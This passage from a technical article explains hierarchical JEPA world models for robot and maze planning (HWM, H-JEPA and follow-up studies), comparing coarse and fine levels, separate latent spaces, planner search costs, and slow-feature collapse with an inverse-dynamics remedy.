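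The robot-arm results come from 50 trials per object, five on each of only ten tasks. With the cup, HWM succeeded every time on six tasks and never on two, so the 70% depends heavily on which tasks the researchers chose. Even so, the flat planner failed in all 100 pick-and-place trials. π0.5-DROID, a robot policy that takes its goals in words, scored 68% with the cup and 36% with the box.

### When the coarse model helps

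The flat planner could have failed because its predictions were poor or because its search went wrong. To find out which, the researchers gave it a photograph of the moment of grasping as an intermediate goal. Its success rate rose from 0% to 80% with both objects, matching HWM's rate when given the same photographs.

The fine model could therefore predict what the arm would do. But to fetch a cup, the arm must first move away from its position in the goal image, and a planner that measures only the distance to that image avoids such movements. In this task, the coarse model helped mainly by providing a good intermediate target.

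The coarse model also predicts more accurately over longer spans. On recordings from DROID, a public collection of videos of people steering real robot arms, the fine model was more accurate up to one second ahead, and the coarse model was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds. Predicting two seconds ahead takes up to 16 consecutive predictions with the fine model and one with the coarse model. The error bounds for stepping and jumping suggest this kind of crossover.

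Longer jumps helped planning in the mazes up to a point. Success on the long routes rose from 50% with jumps of 6 steps to 55% with 8, 77% with 10 and 78% with 12, then fell to 75% with 14.

The learned macro-actions mattered even more. When the coarse planner searched over the raw actions joined end to end, success on the long routes fell from 83% to 37%, because it had many more numbers to choose. On the robot arm, macro-actions with fewer than four numbers often led to plans that made no sense, while larger ones produced subgoals that the fine planner couldn't reach by moving straight towards them.

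### Subgoals that only look good

Adding a coarse level can also make a planner worse. *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) added one to LeWorldModel, a small flat JEPA, and left the original model unchanged. On Push-T, the success rate fell from 52.7% to 38.7% with the goal 50 steps away, and from 18.0% to 15.3% with the goal 75 steps away.

The fine planner didn't cause the failures, since it solved 73.3% of the tasks at 50 steps when it received real future states from the recordings as subgoals. The researchers then compared the coarse model's predictions with the recorded states. The table shows the error for two jumps in a row.

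| Macro-actions | Error after first jump | Error after second jump |
|---|---:|---:|
| From the recording | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| Chosen by the search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The search had found macro-actions that seemed to end almost exactly at the goal but passed through a bad intermediate state. The fine planner receives that intermediate state as its subgoal, so these plans were useless despite their excellent overall scores.

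This can happen because the coarse model learns only from macro-actions that encode real movements, while the search can try any combination of numbers. Caselli and colleagues kept the search close to macro-actions from the recordings, which raised success to 48.7% at 50 steps and 32.7% at 75. Keeping the first coarse plan for the whole episode raised success further to 64.0% at 50 steps, but lowered it to 22.0% at 75, where the plan had more time to go wrong. All these figures are the best from a range of settings. HWM uses a simpler safeguard that limits each number in a macro-action to the range that was common in training.

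Another solution is to shape the macro-actions during training. *Beyond a single latent space* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) pushes their distribution towards a standard bell curve, so that a randomly drawn macro-action resembles those the model learned from. In a navigation task with two rooms, this raised the success rate from 81% to 93.5%, even though the model's predictions became less accurate. In CompPlan, too, the more accurate model wasn't better for planning.

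### H-JEPA: a separate latent space for each level

A drawback of HWM's shared latent space is that the distance to a subgoal includes details that only the fine model needs. For example, a planner choosing a route through a building would measure the distance to a subgoal partly by the position of every joint.

H-JEPA, which Zhang and Terver released in October after also leading the work on HWM, gives every level its own encoder. In the simulated tasks, level 2 takes every second state from level 1 and encodes it again:

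$$z^{(2)}_t = E^{(2)}\big(z^{(1)}_{2t}\big).$$

Higher levels repeat this. One prediction covers 5 environment steps at level 1, 10 at level 2, 20 at level 3 and 40 at level 4. In simplified form, the loss at level $\ell$ is

$$\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)} = \big\| F^{(\ell)}\big(z^{(\ell)}_t, a^{(\ell)}_t\big) - z^{(\ell)}_{t+1} \big\|^2 + \lambda_\ell\, \text{SIGReg}\big(z^{(\ell)}\big),$$

where $a^{(\ell)}_t$ is a learned macro-action above level 1. All levels train at once, so an error at the top also changes the encoders below. The Clockwork VAE also has slower levels with states of their own, but it learns by redrawing video frames and has no planner.

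The subgoal now belongs to a different latent space from the fine model's predictions. The fine planner therefore passes its last prediction through the upper encoder before measuring the distance:

$$\big\| E^{(2)}\big(\hat z^{(1)}\big) - \hat z^{(2)}_{\text{subgoal}} \big\|^2.$$

If level 2 has dropped the joint angles, the robot can reach the subgoal in any pose.

### What the higher levels leave out

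Zhang and colleagues used probes to find out what information each level kept. In one environment, a four-legged robot called an ant walks through a maze. In another, a dot moves between four rooms while a second dot, the distractor, wanders and jumps to a random place about every 35 steps.

The ant's pose and the distractor's position became harder to recover at each higher level. The positions of the ant and the controlled dot remained easy to recover at all four levels.

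The distractor shows why. A 5-step prediction spans one of its random jumps about one time in seven, but a 40-step prediction usually spans at least one. The distractor's position is therefore nearly unpredictable at the top level, and the encoder can lower the prediction loss by leaving it out of the state.

This sorting worked only in some environments. Zhang and colleagues compared how quickly the fastest and slowest parts of each environment changed. In the ant maze, the four rooms and a humanoid robot task, the fastest part changed 3.1 to 12.7 times as quickly as the slowest, and level 2 dropped the fast part. On Push-T, the DROID recordings and a task with a cube, the ratio was only 1.2 to 1.6, and level 2 kept about as much as level 1.

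Six environments are few, and speed is only a rough guide to predictability. A clock's second hand moves quickly but is easy to predict.

### The ant maze

A flat LeWorldModel solved 18% of the ant-maze tasks. H-JEPA solved 39% with two levels, 73% with three and 63% with four. The three-level planner also needed less computation than the flat one. A three-level version with one shared latent space, trained the same way, solved a little more than half as many tasks as H-JEPA. Separate latent spaces also helped somewhat with the cube, but made little difference in the four rooms or on Push-T.

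Zhao and colleagues found a larger benefit in their two-room task. Their planner solved 47% of tasks when both levels used the same states and 93% when the coarse level had its own learned latent space.

One possible reason is that distance in the fine latent space is a poor measure of how far away a goal is. SIGReg pushes the states towards a bell curve in every direction. Zhao and colleagues calculate that in 192 dimensions, two independent points from such a distribution are 19.6 apart on average, with a standard deviation of only 1.0. Two unrelated places are therefore almost always about 20 apart, whether they are in neighbouring rooms or at opposite ends of the maze. In the ant maze, the level-1 distance was nearly constant except close to the goal, so it gave a search that started far away almost no guidance. At higher levels, the distance rose smoothly along the corridors.

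To test how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues still planned with level 1 alone and changed only how they measured distance to the goal. They passed the predicted state and the goal through the upper encoders and compared the outputs. The table shows the results for three-level models.

| Task | Separate flat model | Level 1 plans, level 3 measures distance | All levels plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
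| Four rooms | 41% | 71% | 96% |
| Ant maze | 18% | 22% | 73% |
| Cube | 32% | 14% | 60% |
| Push-T | 40% | 25% | 17% |

In the four rooms, the better distance measure alone accounts for about half of the gain. In the ant maze, it accounts for little of the three-level model's gain. With the other models it helped more there. Measuring distance at the top level gave 31% with a two-level model and 27% with a four-level one, compared with 18% for the flat model. Abstract distances can therefore help by themselves in both mazes, but the three-level model needed subgoals from its higher levels to reach 73%. (The cube task is so short that its planner skips the third level.)

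Subgoals help because they are close enough for the level-1 distance to track progress. In recordings of successful runs through the ant maze, the level-1 distance to the final goal often stalled or grew, and the rank correlation between progress and falling distance was only 0.48. For the distance to the next subgoal, the correlation was 0.94 with both separate and shared latent spaces.

The two levels also benefited from training on different recordings. When Zhang and colleagues trained one level at a time, a two-level planner solved 67% of ant-maze tasks if level 1 had learned from aimless wandering and level 2 from purposeful walks. It solved 2% when they swapped the two kinds of recording. When they trained both levels on all the recordings, the planner solved 40%.

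### An independent test, and the cost of searching

In *WARP-JEPA*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) retrained H-JEPA with its official settings. Using the original planner, the retrained models solved 45% of ant-maze tasks with two levels, 59% with three and 62% with four. The three-level result is lower than the original 73% but far above the original flat planner's 18%.

An episode in the ant maze with three levels took 84 seconds on a fast graphics processor, and searching for plans took all but three of them. Li and colleagues replaced most of the search with small networks that propose 16 or 32 plans at a time, from which the world model picks the best. This cut the time to about 6 seconds and raised success to 81%, without changing the world model.

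The slow search also optimized too hard for the model's predictions. In a two-level Push-T test, a human expert's actions had a predicted cost of 215, where 0 means that the plan ends exactly at the goal. The search found actions with a predicted cost of 16.9 but solved only 42% of the tasks, while the proposal networks had a predicted cost of 73.7 and solved 48%. That difference in success is within the margin of error, but the search's much lower predicted cost didn't lead to a higher success rate.

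Other groups also replace part of the search with a learned generator. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models* (2026) uses one for HWM's coarse level. *SAGE* (2026) adds learned subgoals and action proposals to LeWorldModel, which raised success from 0% to 48.7% on one set of robot tasks and from 0% to 58% on another.

### Why more levels failed on Push-T

On Push-T, H-JEPA solved 45% of tasks with two levels, 17% with three and 0.7% with four, compared with 40% for the flat model. The version with a shared latent space also got worse with three or more levels.

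Zhang and colleagues blame a shortage of training data. A four-level model needs recordings of at least 121 steps because its top level trains on several 40-step jumps in a row, and Push-T recordings average 125 steps. The three-level model could use only 58% as many training clips as the flat model, and the four-level model only 14%.

Li and colleagues suggest instead that a 40-step jump is too coarse for a task in which the agent repeatedly touches and releases the block. Their own four-level models failed with every planner they tried, so a better search doesn't solve the problem.

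The shortage of data fits the four-level results better. The bottom level of that model predicts only 5 steps at a time, yet it solved just 1.3% of tasks when it planned alone. Long jumps in the planner can't explain that failure, although training the long jumps may have damaged the encoder that all levels share. Either way, deeper stacks need longer recordings, and another level won't necessarily help.

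### A state that kept the scene and lost the robot

In the simulated tasks, the camera and background never changed, but the DROID recordings come from many rooms with different lighting and objects. When Zhang and colleagues trained on these recordings using only prediction and SIGReg, the resulting plans were no better than leaving the robot arm still.

The encoder had learned to recognize the scene. Suppose the cleaner's training data come from a thousand flats, and the latent state records only which flat it is in. The flat never changes during a recording, so the predictor can copy the current state and make no error. The encoder can also spread the states for the thousand flats in a bell curve, so SIGReg doesn't penalize them. But the predicted state is the same whether the cleaner turns left or right, so a planner can't use it to choose between the two.

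This is slow-feature collapse, which can also affect contrastive predictive coding. Zhang and colleagues prove that when scenes vary enough, no guard that checks only the overall distribution of the states can rule it out. Detecting it requires comparing states from the same recording. In the DROID models, 75% of the variation in the latent states was between recordings, compared with 28% in the cube task.

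Unlike in ordinary collapse, where the state loses all information, this encoder's state still contains most of what determines the next image, because walls and furniture fill most of the picture. But it omits the robot. Value equivalence permits a model to leave out whatever doesn't affect decisions, and this encoder did almost the reverse by keeping the background and leaving out the robot.

The remedy is a loss for recovering actions, also called an inverse-dynamics loss. A small network $I$ receives two consecutive states and has to work out which action came between them:

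$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{idm}} = \big\| I(z_t, z_{t+1}) - a_t \big\|^2.$$

If the state records only the scene, the two inputs are identical and the network's best prediction is the average action. With actions scaled to a variance of 1, its average error per action dimension is then about 1. Zhang and colleagues weighted this loss by 100 at level 1, so a collapsed encoder would incur a penalty of about 100.

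Each plan's score measures how closely its path followed that of the person who had steered the arm. 100% means the paths were the same, and 0% means the plan was no better than staying still. In one series of one-level models, those with the action loss reached about 31%, while the best model without it peaked at about 8% and later fell far below zero. Adding a second level improved the score further, and a separate latent space for that level did better than a shared one.

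SIGReg remained necessary even with the action loss, because without it the states varied in at most 14 independent directions out of 384. With SIGReg but no action loss, the states varied in many directions but planning still failed, so checking only for that variety would miss the problem. A more useful test is to feed the predictor the actions from a different recording, which changed the collapsed models' predictions by less than 5%.

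The DROID scores come from 16 short clips, and no robot carried out the plans. In a simulated cube task, plans below a certain score never succeeded, but most plans above it failed too. HWM did control a real arm after training partly on DROID, but it used a frozen encoder pretrained on video, so its training couldn't remove information about the robot from the latent state.

The problem extends beyond changing backgrounds. *MotionJEPA* (2026) reports that in three simple games, LeWorldModel with its default settings kept only slow or static features, such as the score in Pong. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) argues that most guards check overall statistics and can miss when information that matters for control is lost.

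Recovering actions requires recordings with action labels, which ordinary video lacks. Zhang and colleagues tried a substitute that rewards change in the states over time. It kept the predictor sensitive to actions, but none of the models' plans did clearly better than keeping the arm still.

A single step may also reveal too little about an action's effects. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) recovers a whole sequence of actions from the states before and after it. It proves that if the recovery is exact, the state keeps every direction in which those actions can move the system. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses an action loss to divide the state into a part the agent controls and a part it doesn't.

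The part outside the agent's control can matter too. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Vlad Sobal and others with three dots, one stationary, one controlled by the actions and one moving at random. A probe estimated each dot's position from the model's state, and guessing would have given an error of 0.235. When the model was trained by prediction, the probe could locate the stationary dot (0.066) but not the controlled one (0.277). When the model was trained to recover actions, the probe could locate the controlled dot (0.035) but not the stationary one (0.272). A cup on a table is like the stationary dot until the gripper touches it, and a planner that has to fetch the cup needs to know where it is.
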